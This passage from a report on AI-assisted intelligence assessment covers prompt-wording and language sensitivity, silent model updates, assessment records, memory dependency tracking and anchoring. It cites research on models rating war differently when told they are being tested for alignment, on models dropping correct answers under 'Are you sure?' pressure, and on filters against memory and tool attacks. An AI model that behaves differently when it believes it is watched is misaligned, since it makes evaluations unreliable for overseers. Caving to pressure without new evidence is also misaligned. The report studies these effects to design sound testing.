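All five models produced answers that differed in substance when given identical prompts at a temperature of 1. The researchers then wrote two alternative wordings for each point in the prompt and mixed them to make 20 equivalent prompts, which they ran on the four OpenAI models at a temperature of 0. The answers still differed more than expected from similar texts, but much less than they had at a temperature of 1. For three of the models, rewording caused about as much inconsistency as sampling with identical prompts at a temperature of 0.2, while for GPT-4 it caused less.

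The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that equivalent rewordings can produce more inconsistency than temperature sampling for most of the models. That claim better fits the results from a second set of prompts, in which the researchers changed the crisis, the model's role or the country making the decision. For most models, those changes had about the same effect as a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8. But an analyst would not consider a question about a different crisis equivalent. The results more firmly support the conclusion that a change of wording can change a judgment even when the temperature is set to zero.

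### Results from newer models

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) come closest to a follow-up in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI. They ran eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, five times on each prompt at a temperature of 1. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose among five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use.

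A model made the same choice in all five runs on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The researchers shuffled the options for each run, but the models had only a slight preference for any position in the list, so the order probably explains little of the disagreement.

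Jensen and colleagues added sentences to the prompt saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option. This increased the share of nuclear choices by 8.3 points for DeepSeek and about 4 points for GPT and GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. An analyst might reasonably treat a threat to the state's survival as new information, so these figures don't measure sensitivity to equivalent rewordings.

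*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It describes the same odds to seven models as either gains or losses, much as one might say that 80 percent of hostages would live or that 20 percent would die. Repeated answers to the same description disagreed 7 percent of the time, while answers to the two descriptions disagreed 34 percent of the time. Intelligence questions are prone to this variation in wording, since one analyst may ask whether a ceasefire will hold and another whether it will collapse.

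On questions with known answers, rewording also tends to matter more than resampling. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared the two at a temperature of 0.7 in 12 combinations of model and test. In 11 of them, rewording changed whether the answer was correct more often than resampling did. For the small model Qwen-3 8B, for example, answers differed on 6.6 percent of repeats and 17.2 percent of rewordings. Shrivastava and colleagues found the reverse at a temperature of 1, perhaps because random sampling can vary the text of a free-form policy recommendation much more.

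A sentence that adds nothing about the situation can also change a model's judgment. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given forecasts of its success, popular support, casualties and cost. The average rating was 20.7. When he put "You are tested for alignment with human values" before the same text, the overall average fell to 7.3, and the average for every model dropped. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12.

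Given that result, if an agency's test prompt mentions an evaluation and its working prompt does not, the test may measure behaviour that the agency's analysts will never see.

### Asking in another language

Intelligence agencies work with sources in many languages, and an analyst may question a system in any of them. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, ten times each. Half of the statements were pro-Russian and half were pro-Ukrainian. He subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a score between −100 and 100.

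The models favoured Ukraine in every language, but more strongly in Ukrainian (−70.5) than in Russian (−45.0). Random variation can explain very little of that 25.5-point gap. Even if a single rating had a run-to-run standard deviation of 10 points, averaging over statements, repetitions and models would reduce the effect on the gap to about 1.2 points. Scores were also more pro-Ukrainian in the languages of countries that had given Ukraine more aid relative to their economies. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training data, but he did not trace any.

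Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured run-to-run variation. They gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis, in English, Spanish and French. Across four runs in each language, the largest standard deviation of any difference between languages was 1.09 units. GPT-5.2's economic score was 1.72 units further left in French than in English, and GPT-3.5's was 4.78 units further right. The differences that held up best when the researchers varied the mix of statements were each more than twice their standard deviation across runs.

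A difference between languages could come from a translation error, so the researchers tried a second, independent translation. Of the 13 differences that were robust in the first translation, 12 persisted in the second. Language does not always have this much effect. Qwen-2.5 had no robust differences in the main test, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that found very few differences across 239 policy statements in five Western European languages.

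The language a model reasons in may matter more than the language of the question. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate, and ran each condition 30 times. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese runs. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

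Touchent then took the scenario in which the nuclear power was already winning and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, while keeping the question in English. The launch rate was 93 percent with English reasoning and 37 percent with Japanese. It had been 40 percent with no instruction about reasoning, so telling the model to write its analysis in English, the language of the question, more than doubled the rate. With 30 runs, chance accounts for about 18 points either way around 40 percent, far less than the 53-point increase. An agency should therefore state the reasoning language in its standing instructions and keep the wording of that instruction the same.

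### How much of this is an artefact of scoring

Some researchers think prompt sensitivity is mostly a product of rigid scoring. Automatic scoring often looks for an exact string or compares the probabilities the model gives to the labels A, B, C and D. It then marks a right answer as wrong if the answer comes in an unexpected form, and some prompts encourage unexpected forms more than others.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested the effect of wording with 12 prompt templates, seven models and six sets of questions. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On mathematics problems, where the automatic scorer already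 recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

Overall accuracy can be much steadier than earlier studies suggested, but individual answers still changed with the template. When people checked a sample of the answers, those from all 12 templates were either all right or all wrong on 73 percent of questions, and on only 52 percent of the hardest science set. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found the same pattern in 13 models. Paraphrasing changed overall accuracy little, but individual answers switched between right and wrong, in some cases on more than 23 percent of questions. An agency publishes individual judgments, so these switches matter even when the gains and losses cancel out in overall accuracy.

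The prompt for the AI judge that Hua and colleagues recommend can also be worded in many ways. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 prompts for AI judges and found no feature of their wording that consistently made different judges agree more.

Better evidence that wording hardly matters comes from questions that are easy for strong models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), the leading models answered 97 to 99 percent of law school admission questions correctly whether they were given no special prompt, an expert persona or a restricted answer format. A model that is nearly always right has few uncertain answers that a different prompt could change. Touchent's results fit this explanation, since most of the models whose choices didn't vary with the language already chose to launch almost every time. Intelligence questions are often uncertain, so small changes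 in wording or language could affect the answers.

For probability judgments, the scoring argument applies more to words than to numbers. The directive gives "likely" and "probable" the same band, so a program that counts them as different answers will report a change that isn't there. Sorting numbers into bands can also exaggerate small movements near a boundary. But if one wording produces 40 percent and another 65 percent, synonyms can't explain the difference. The tester should therefore compare the numbers first and the terms second. The required answer format may also affect the number, so it should be part of the test. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) notes that forcing a model to choose from set options can produce different answers from those it gives freely.

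### When the model changes

Vendors usually announce when they retire a model, but they may not announce when they change the model behind an alias such as "gpt-5.4". *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an inexpensive way to detect such changes. The researchers sent short requests every hour to 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and recorded the probability assigned to a single output token. They flagged a change when the results differed greatly from the service's earlier ones, and concluded that undisclosed changes were widespread. This method does not show what changed or whether the change affects any judgment.

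Several studies have found changes in model behaviour over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises one by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Behaviour may change even when the model's name includes a date. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), eight runs with a dated version of GPT-4o showed a strong effect in May 2026, and eight runs of the same test in June showed none. The paper attributes the difference to an unannounced update, but this is an inference from one case, and the vendor may have changed something else about how it ran the model.

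Levy Yeyati and colleagues' economic scores show how easily a test of a replacement can miss the change. Lower numbers are further left.

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |

The three generations of OpenAI model look almost identical in English, but in French the score moved by more than 6 units. An agency that compared the old and new models only in English would have approved the replacement, believing it made little difference.

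How much models differ also depends on the subject. Jensen and colleagues compared every pair of their eight models and found significant differences in 27 of 28 pairs on crisis escalation, but in none on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, where nearly every answer was no. Even models from the same vendor can differ greatly. In Touchent's evenly balanced scenario in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended a launch, Claude Haiku 4.5 did in a third of runs, and Claude Sonnet did in 93 percent.

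The model is only one part of the system. An engineer may add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every question, and Chupilkin's war study shows the effect one line can have. The agency may also rebuild its retrieval index, the catalogue its search tool uses to find documents. The system could then read a two-year-old report for the first time, even though the archive has received nothing new.

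*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for all such updates, the share of a fixed set of test questions on which the outcome changes:

$$D = \Pr\left[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\right]$$

Here $g(x)$ is the system's outcome for question $x$, which for an agency could be the probability band. Two batches of runs from the same system will also differ on some questions, so the agency needs to measure that difference for comparison. If two batches from the old system differ on 12 of 100 questions, and the old and new systems differ on 30, the update has probably changed something. The measure doesn't detect shifts within a band or changes in the reasons, so the agency should compare those separately.

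*AI Assurance* (2026) warns that changing the model and the prompt at the same time is especially risky, and advises testing each change separately. Testing them separately takes planning, because engineers often rewrite prompts to suit a new model. If the agency rents its models, it also has to finish the comparison before the date the vendor sets for withdrawing the old one.

### Neither new information nor different reasoning

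Suppose the agency replaces its model in April and the border judgment moves from "unlikely" to "likely" on the same documents. The directive's first reason for a change, new information, doesn't apply. A rebuilt index is a slightly harder case, because an old report retrieved for the first time is new to the system. But the agency already held the report, and a reader told of "new information" would assume that something had happened or that a source had come forward.

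"Different reasoning" is also the wrong description of the change, even if the new model gives a different argument. In Chupilkin's war study, the added sentence produced both the new ratings and the greater weight on civilian casualties. An analyst could have wrongly described that greater weight as a reassessment.

A better model's output may show that the January assessment relied too heavily on a trade agreement. If an analyst examines that point and agrees, she has changed her reasoning and can say so, even though the point came from a model. Without that step, the accurate explanation is that the agency changed its software, and the directive has no category for that. The reader would also want to know whether the new system is more accurate, which the changed judgment alone can't show. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the vendor may not actually be running the model named in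 official documentation. In that case, the agency can't give the accurate explanation because it doesn't know that anything changed.

### Freezing the wording, averaging or reporting the range

The easiest protection against prompt sensitivity is to freeze the prompt, using the same stored wording every time. A difference between the January and June judgments then can't be due to a change in wording. But the agency also keeps any bias in that wording, and repeated runs won't reveal it. The same prompt may also affect a new model differently, and it can become outdated as events change. If the government closes half of its crossings, the old wording may no longer cover what the reader needs to know.

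Averaging over several wordings reduces the influence of any one of them. It need not take more computing. With the standard deviations from the earlier example, 5.9 points for wording and 4 for chance, 20 runs of a single wording give an average with a standard deviation of about 5.9 points, because repetition does nothing about the wording. Two runs of each of ten wordings also make 20 runs, but the standard deviation falls to about 2.1:

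$$\sqrt{\frac{5.9^2}{10} + \frac{4^2}{20}} \approx 2.1$$

Experts have to spend extra time writing ten versions and checking that they mean the same thing. Averaging also makes the result harder to explain, since 20 runs come with 20 justifications and none of them led to the average. If half of the wordings give about 30 percent and half about 80, the average of 55 describes neither group, and the tester should look for an ambiguity in the question before publishing anything.

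Reporting the range shows the reader the most about how fragile the judgment is. "Between 48 and 66 percent, depending on how we put the question" is honest, but it spans two of the directive's bands and may leave an official unsure how to use it. The range also tends to widen as the tester tries more wordings, so ranges from two assessments are comparable only if both used the same number of wordings.

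For a question that an agency expects to revisit, the best compromise is probably to use the same set of about ten wordings each time, publish the average and keep the individual results on file. If the results fall in more than one band, the agency should say so in the product. A one-off question may not justify that effort, but even three wordings would show whether the answer depends heavily on the wording.

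## Recording the earlier judgment and deciding when the system sees it

An agency needs more than the January report to explain in June how a judgment has changed. The report probably contains the word "unlikely" and two or three reasons, but it leaves out the exact question, the spread of the system's answers, and the documents the system received but did not cite. Without these, nobody can repeat the January assessment or work out why the June answer is different.

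### What an assessment record holds

An assessment record contains the judgment and everything needed to compare it with a later run's judgment. Here is an invented record for the border question, based on two runs of each of ten wordings.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will Country A close all its road and rail crossings with Country B to commercial traffic for at least 48 hours between 12 January and 12 April 2026? |
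| Published judgment | "The government is unlikely to close the border in the next 90 days." Initial coverage. |
| Probability | 31 percent, the average of 20 runs |
| Spread | Averages for the ten wordings run from 22 to 41 percent, all "unlikely" |
| Confidence | Low. Only two documents come from people with access to the cabinet. |
| Evidence file | 14 documents in their original order, the latest dated 10 January, with a fingerprint of the file |
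| Documents cited as reasons | 3 (trade agreement), 7 (customs revenue), 11 (interior minister's speech) |
| Earlier judgments relied on | Assessment of 5 December that the army is not mobilising |
| Assumptions | The trade agreement stays in force, and the government needs the customs revenue |
| Indicators | Up: troops arrive at the crossings, or ministers suspend the trade agreement. Down: ministers extend the agreement. |
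| Prompt | Full text of all ten wordings and the standing instructions; reasoning in English |
| System | Model name and dated version, temperature 1, search off, random seeds, time of each run |
| Earlier judgment in the input | None |
| Outputs | All 20 answers in full, plus any changes the analyst made |

The dates in the question affect how the two probabilities compare. If the June question also covers 90 days, its period runs from June to September, so the two probabilities describe different periods. If the deadline is fixed instead, the probability can fall simply because less time remains. For example, if the risk of closure is constant and 45 of the 90 days pass without a closure, the probability for the remaining days falls from 31 to about 17 percent, and "unlikely" becomes "very unlikely".

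Confidence and spread also need separate fields. Twenty runs on one unreliable source could agree almost perfectly, but the analyst should still have low confidence in the judgment. The indicators are useful because writing them down before the new evidence arrives makes it harder to invent a reason for revision afterwards. If troops reach the crossings in May, the analyst can point to a reason for revision that she committed to in January.

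The fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the evidence file. If anyone later edits or removes a document, the file will no longer match the code. Keeping the full outputs matters because the agency may be unable to reproduce them. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) stored every model response from their experiments so that others can recompute the results from the stored copies.

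### Pasting in the last report or searching for it

The simplest way to give a system its earlier judgment is to paste the last report into the prompt. This needs no new software, and the analyst knows exactly what the system received. But the published text usually omits much of the uncertainty in the record. A system that relies on the text alone can repeat the "layering" that the Senate committee found in the Iraq assessments, in which analysts built on earlier conclusions without carrying forward the uncertainty.

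Comparing each report only with the one before can also hide a gradual change. If the probability rises from 31 to 36 to 41 to 46 percent, each step is small enough to pass as ordinary variation, but the total increase is 15 points. The analyst should compare the new judgment with the first record in the series as well as the latest one.

An agency with thousands of products will probably want the system to search for past judgments itself. The search tool ranks passages by how well they match the request and puts the top few into the prompt. It may return an edition the agency has replaced, or miss a relevant product that uses different words. The analyst can catch either error by requiring the system to list the products it found. A harder problem arises when the search finds the right product and it accurately records the agency's earlier judgment, but the reasons for that judgment no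 longer hold.

### A conclusion that outlives its reasons

In the invented record, the January judgment relies on the December assessment that the army is not mobilising. Suppose the December assessment relied on one source, and in March the agency recalls that source's reports as fabricated. The recall notice lists the reports but not the December or January assessments, because whoever wrote it had no reason to know which products had used the reports. In June, a search for "border closure" returns the January assessment with no sign that part of its support has been withdrawn.

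Wang and colleagues simulated this problem with software packages. An AI agent had to publish packages that passed verification and hold back those that failed. For example, a library might use a model signed with a security key. If the owner revoked the key, the library would no longer pass, but the notice would name only the key. The agent could consult its memory of earlier checks or pay for a new one.

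When its memory stored separate facts, the agent published 62 percent of the packages that failed because of something further up the chain. The rate was 55 percent when the failure was one step away and 71 percent when it was three or more steps away. Enlarging the search results lowered the rate, but the agent published 25 percent of these packages even when the system could see its entire memory while writing to it and reading from it.

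The researchers' remedy, Tether, adds to each stored verdict a list of the exact items it rests on. Before the agent sees a stored verdict, a program follows these links through the whole memory. If anything along the chain has failed or has a newer version, the program shows the verdict as unsettled, and the agent normally checks again. In the main test, the agent with Tether published 4 of the 1,364 packages with a failure further up the chain, or 0.3 percent. It also made 37 percent fewer verification calls than an agent that checked everything. Marking every old verdict as unsettled after any failure was just as safe for these packages but took 32 percent more checks than Tether.

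Wang and colleagues trace the idea to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which stored the justification for each belief and withdrew the belief when a premise failed. They add a language model that extracts the links from ordinary conversation, and this step can introduce errors. In the main test, the user stated each dependency in the same session as the verdict. The share of these packages that the agent wrongly published rose to 9.4 percent when the dependency came up in an earlier session and to 22.1 percent when it came up later. Nearly all of these errors involved a missing link. A less capable model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, missed more links and failures, and wrongly published 30 percent even in the main test.

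An agency should therefore fill in the links when it finishes an assessment, while the analyst and the system still have the evidence in front of them. Reconstructing the links after a source is discredited will be much less reliable.

Unlike a software package, which fails if any of its components fails, an intelligence judgment based on 14 documents may survive the loss of one. Tether's "unsettled" label suits such judgments well, because a recalled source is a reason to rerun the assessment but doesn't make the opposite judgment true. The rule about newer versions would suit them less. Even in the simulation, the rule withdrew 9.6 percent of the verdicts that were still good, and an agency whose files change every day would probably get many more false alarms. The agency could limit the trigger to recalls, corrections and changed assumptions.

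### Logging every revision

A set of linked records shows what the agency thought on each publication date, but not how the system moved from one judgment to the next. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes Nous, a memory that logs every revision. For each attribute of a person or thing, Nous stores a probability for every possible value. When new information arrives, it updates the probabilities and adds an entry to the log containing the old probabilities, the new ones, the time, the text of the evidence and a measure of surprise. Surprise is

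$$S = -\log_2 p$$

where $p$ is the probability that Nous gave the reported value beforehand. If it gave border closure 30 percent and a report arrives that the government has decided to close, the surprise is about 1.7 bits. With only two possible outcomes and a source of reliability $r$, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{rp}{rp + (1-r)(1-p)}$$

A report with a reliability of 0.9 raises the probability of closure from 30 to 79 percent, while one with a reliability of 0.6 raises it only to 39 percent. The log entry would let a reviewer find the report that caused the change and question its weight.

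The log is useful for auditing even if this kind of updating doesn't make the system more accurate, and Singh's results on accuracy are mixed. On part of LoCoMo, a standard test of memory for long conversations, Nous did no better than a version that simply kept the latest value. Singh attributes this to the test, which rarely includes contradictory information from sources of differing reliability. He then wrote 60 scenarios with more of these contradictions and had the system estimate reliability from how confidently each statement was worded. In the four realistic types of scenario, Nous answered every question correctly, while keeping the latest value scored 67 percent and a language model that read all the statements scored 90 percent.

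Nous got every case wrong in a fifth type of scenario, where the false statements sounded confident and the true ones hesitant. Intelligence sources can easily fit that pattern, since a fabricator may sound certain and a careful source may hedge. Singh proposes capping a statement's reliability according to its origin, so that confident wording can never raise it above the cap. With the cap, 50 false statements from a low-trust channel could not overturn a belief based on four trusted ones. The system still accepted the false belief when the same claims arrived through a trusted intermediary, much as a fabricated claim might reach an agency through a friendly service's report. The cap also reduced accuracy from 100 to 54 percent when correct information came through a low-trust channel.

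In Nous, stored probabilities drift towards equal values if no new information arrives, so with two outcomes a 31 percent probability rises towards 50. That may be sensible for an assistant's memory of a user's job, but it would be a mistake in an assessment record. A published judgment should stay exactly as the agency published it, or the June comparison will start from a number that nobody approved. The agency can keep a separate working estimate that changes.

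Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller entry in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*. For each belief, their system stores its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence behind it, the reliability of the source and a score for how open the belief is to manipulation. Storing strength and uncertainty separately roughly matches the directive's distinction between likelihood and confidence, which a single probability would lose. Before a revision takes effect, a filter compares the revision's size with the evidence for it and can block a large change with little support.

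As a security filter, the prototype cut unsafe responses from 67.9 to 8.2 percent on 1,013 cases of deception using images and text, and it wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless cases. It also reduced the share of attacks that got through from 6.5 percent to zero on 400 attacks through tools and memory. Li and colleagues did not test whether a reviewer could use the stored beliefs to reconstruct why an assessment changed, so the argument for using their design in intelligence work depends on what the entries contain.

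An agency could combine these methods by keeping a permanent record for each published judgment, linked to the evidence and to earlier judgments, and a log of what happened between publications. The log would be most useful for a daily crisis product, where a judgment may change several times before anyone writes a full assessment.

### How rarely memory systems keep an audit trail

Products sold with "memory" are unlikely to provide all of this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on AI systems that carry information from one session to the next. It found that research concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it, recovering from errors or deleting it. It calls rollback "the rarest capability", but an agency that withdrew a fabricated source would need rollback to undo the bad entry and whatever followed from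 it.

Research on audit trails also has gaps. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what AI agents do and why. None of the benchmarks it catalogued tested a complete chain from sources through intermediate steps to the final output, and few of the systems reported any protection against later changes to the trail. The review selected works by following citations from 15 starting points, so a suitable system may exist outside its sample. Still, its findings give a buyer good reason to ask for a demonstration.

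It also separates evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that merely influenced it. A false item in memory can cause a decision without supporting it. The assessment record needs to include both the full evidence file and the documents cited as reasons, because an uncited document may have influenced the judgment. Checking whether the cited reasons produced the judgment requires a separate test.

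### When a model sees its own first answer

Once the record exists, the agency has to decide whether the system should see it before making the new judgment. The answers in the CFO study may have been stable partly because the prompt included earlier answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues measured this kind of effect directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025).

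The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt repeated the question and offered another model's answer, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. The researchers invented the other model, so they could make its answer agree or disagree with Gemma's, or withhold it. The second prompt included Gemma's first answer in half of the conditions and showed "xx" in its place in the other half. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in every condition.

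| Other model's answer | Gemma changed its answer, first answer hidden | Gemma changed its answer, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Withheld | about 12% | 0% |
| Same | almost 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12 percent, which follows from the averages, is the most useful figure here for an agency. Gemma had received no new information in that row, so the changes came only from random sampling and small differences in the prompt. Showing Gemma its first answer eliminated them. A system shown its January judgment may therefore look perfectly consistent even if it would otherwise have answered differently.

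Seeing its first answer also made Gemma more confident in it. When the other model's answer was withheld, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right with its first answer hidden, but about 21 percentage points too high with it shown. Nothing justified the increase. Similarly, an assessment that an agency reissues every quarter could come to look more certain just because it is repeated.

Copying alone does not explain the effect. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even and sometimes presented the wrong answer as the model's own. The model rejected this planted answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when its real first answer was displayed. But it kept the wrong answer to this trivial question in about a quarter of cases, though in some of these the other model had also endorsed it.

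Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to stick to a visible first answer. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025), Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models on memory and evaluation tasks and also found evaluations that favoured a model's own initial choice. An agency should run the same comparison on its own system before relying on these percentages, because vendors have since replaced many models of that generation and a question about latitude, unlike a 90-day forecast, has a definite answer.

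### Too much weight on disagreement

Even with its first answer hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence too much when the other model disagreed. The average drop was 2.58 times what it should have been under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior probability with new evidence. When the other model agreed, Gemma adjusted its confidence by almost the correct amount.

Suppose that a model is 80 percent confident and another model with 70 percent accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

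$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 63\%$$

A fall 2.58 times as large would bring it to about 37 percent and reverse the answer. Even when the prompt described the advice as no better than chance, Gemma switched more than half of the time when its initial confidence was below 77 percent.

This complicates the case for hiding the earlier judgment. When the other model disagreed and the first answer was hidden, Gemma's final confidence in that answer was 30 points too low on average. With the first answer shown, it was less than 9 points too high, because attachment to the old answer counteracted the overreaction. But an agency can't count on the two errors cancelling, because their sizes will differ between models and questions, and attachment to the old answer did the most harm when there was nothing new to react to. The advice in this experiment was also only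 another model's opinion, which resembles a dissent from another agency more than a new intelligence report. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the model would handle a document it had to interpret.

### Changing an answer without new evidence

An editor who reads "unlikely" and types "Are you sure?" has added no information about the border. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues tested how ten models respond to such challenges in *Are You Sure?* (2023), which introduced the FlipFlop experiment. A simulated user gave a model a classification task, challenged its answer and recorded whether the model changed it. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46 percent of their answers. They gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, but accuracy still fell by an average of 17 points because most first answers were right.

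How often models changed their answers depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. They changed 23.5 percent of answers when asked "Are you absolutely certain about that?", 57.3 percent when told "I don't think so, are you sure?", and 54.4 percent when told that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong. Models also varied widely, with GPT-4 changing 12.8 percent of its answers and Claude 1.3 changing 61.6 percent.

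Those models are out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but researchers still consider the problem open. *Certainty robustness* (2026) introduces a benchmark built around the same question, "Are you sure?" It counts how often a model keeps a right answer, abandons a right answer, corrects a wrong answer, or repeats a wrong answer. An agency needs all four counts because a system that never changes its answer would also ignore a justified correction.

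*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) used sustained argument instead of a single challenge. Every leading model tested eventually accepted, or stopped rejecting, claims it had first dismissed with phrases such as "absolutely incorrect". The models could also give evidence for their original position when challenged. The published summary doesn't report how often the models reversed across repeated runs, and it groups models that adopted the claim with those that only suspended judgment. The results therefore show that current models can give way under pressure, but not how often they would do so in an ordinary exchange with an editor.

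A persuasive argument can be a legitimate reason for the system to reason differently, even though it adds no new information about the border. If an editor points out that the trade agreement expires in March, the system should reconsider. To separate the argument from the editor's pressure, the agency can write the point down as a short, neutral document and add it to the evidence file for a new set of runs. If the judgment changes in those runs, the agency has a record of the argument the system received. If it changed only in the original conversation, the editor's insistence probably caused the change.

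### Showing or hiding the earlier judgment

If the system sees the January judgment, it can write the comparison that the change standard requires in the same run. It can also detect that an important document from the January file is missing from the June one. But it may stay close to 31 percent because it has seen that number, then produce reasons for staying there. The reader will probably take the repeated judgment as independent confirmation.

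Hiding the earlier judgment removes that anchor but leaves the system unable to explain a change. Suppose the June runs average 39 percent. The system may give excellent reasons for 39 without explaining why the estimate is no longer 31. If the agency publishes each new estimate without investigating, its assessments can drift from quarter to quarter for reasons unrelated to events.

Deleting the earlier judgment from the prompt is not enough to hide it, because an agent may find the old product in the archive or a recent document that quotes its conclusion. The agency should exclude its own past judgments on the question from the search and check the evidence file for quotations from them. It should keep the reporting that those products used, which may still be relevant. Filtering the documents will not remove a well-known judgment, such as the Iran estimate, that the model learned in training.

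### A blind run followed by an informed comparison

An agency can get most of the benefit of both choices by separating the new judgment from the comparison. In the blind step, the system assesses the current evidence file without access to the earlier judgment, using the stored set of wordings and the usual number of runs. The agency then locks the result so that nobody can adjust it after comparing it with the earlier judgment.

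In the informed step, a new session receives both records and both evidence files. The system lists what differs between them, including the question, the documents, the assumptions, the model and the reasoning, and marks which of the January indicators have since occurred. It does not produce a new probability, because telling a system that its answer conflicts with the agency's earlier position is rather like telling it that a teacher disagrees. Attachment to a visible answer and overreaction to disagreement could both distort the number.

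The comparison may still reveal a mistake. Suppose the blind June runs average 60 percent, "likely", and the comparison shows that the June file lacks January's document on customs revenue, which is still valid. The analyst adds the document and repeats the blind step, and the average falls to 51 percent, "roughly even chance". She has to keep both results and record why she did the second set of runs. Otherwise, an analyst who disliked a change could keep finding omissions until the old judgment returned.

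The procedure requires at least one extra run per assessment, and more when the blind step has to be repeated. It also doesn't show how much of the difference came from a new model. To measure that, the analyst needs a baseline rerun, in which the current system assesses January's evidence file.

None of the studies described here tests the whole procedure. Kumaran and colleagues came closest by comparing hidden and visible first answers on the same questions. Their experiment supports keeping the first answer out of the blind step, but it had no separate comparison step and no evidence file that changed over time.

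An agency could test the procedure on past questions with known outcomes, using an early and a late evidence file for each. It could score the accuracy of three versions of the system: one that never sees the earlier judgment, one that sees it from the start, and one that follows the two steps. It could also measure anchoring by planting a false earlier judgment. If half of the runs receive a January record of 31 percent and the other half receive the same record altered to 60 percent, any consistent difference in their June judgments comes from the altered number. If the June judgments averaged 44 and 52 percent, 8 of the 29 points, or about 28 percent of the false difference, would have carried over.

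## Deciding whether a difference is a real change

Suppose an agency asks its AI system in January how likely a ceasefire is to hold for the next 90 days, and the system answers 70 percent, or "likely". In June the agency asks again with a newer model and a newer evidence file, and the answer is 84 percent, or "very likely". Before explaining the 14-point increase, an analyst needs to know whether it exceeds chance variation and how much of it came from the new model.

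### How far apart two results must be

Suppose runs on the same evidence file have a standard deviation of 4 points, about what AuditForecast showed. If the agency ran each system only once, both answers would vary by that amount, so the difference between them would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 4 \approx 5.7$ points. On unchanged evidence, two single runs would therefore differ by no more than about 11 points (1.96 × 5.7) 95 percent of the time. A rise of 14 points would probably be more than chance, but a rise from 70 to 80 might not be.

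Averages are easier to tell apart. The standard error measures how far an average typically lies from the value that endless runs would give. For the difference between two averages it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation and $n$ the number of runs on each side. With ten runs on each side, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so chance alone would produce a difference of more than 3.5 points only 5 percent of the time. If the tester estimates the standard deviation from those same runs, the limit rises to about 3.8.

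A test with that limit will still miss many small changes. If the true change is exactly 3.5 points, about half of all tests will fail to detect it. To detect a true change of $d$ points 80 percent of the time, each side needs roughly

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 s^2}{d^2}$$

| True change | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 3 |
| 5 points | 10 |
| 3 points | 28 |
| 2 points | 63 |
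| 1 point | 251 |

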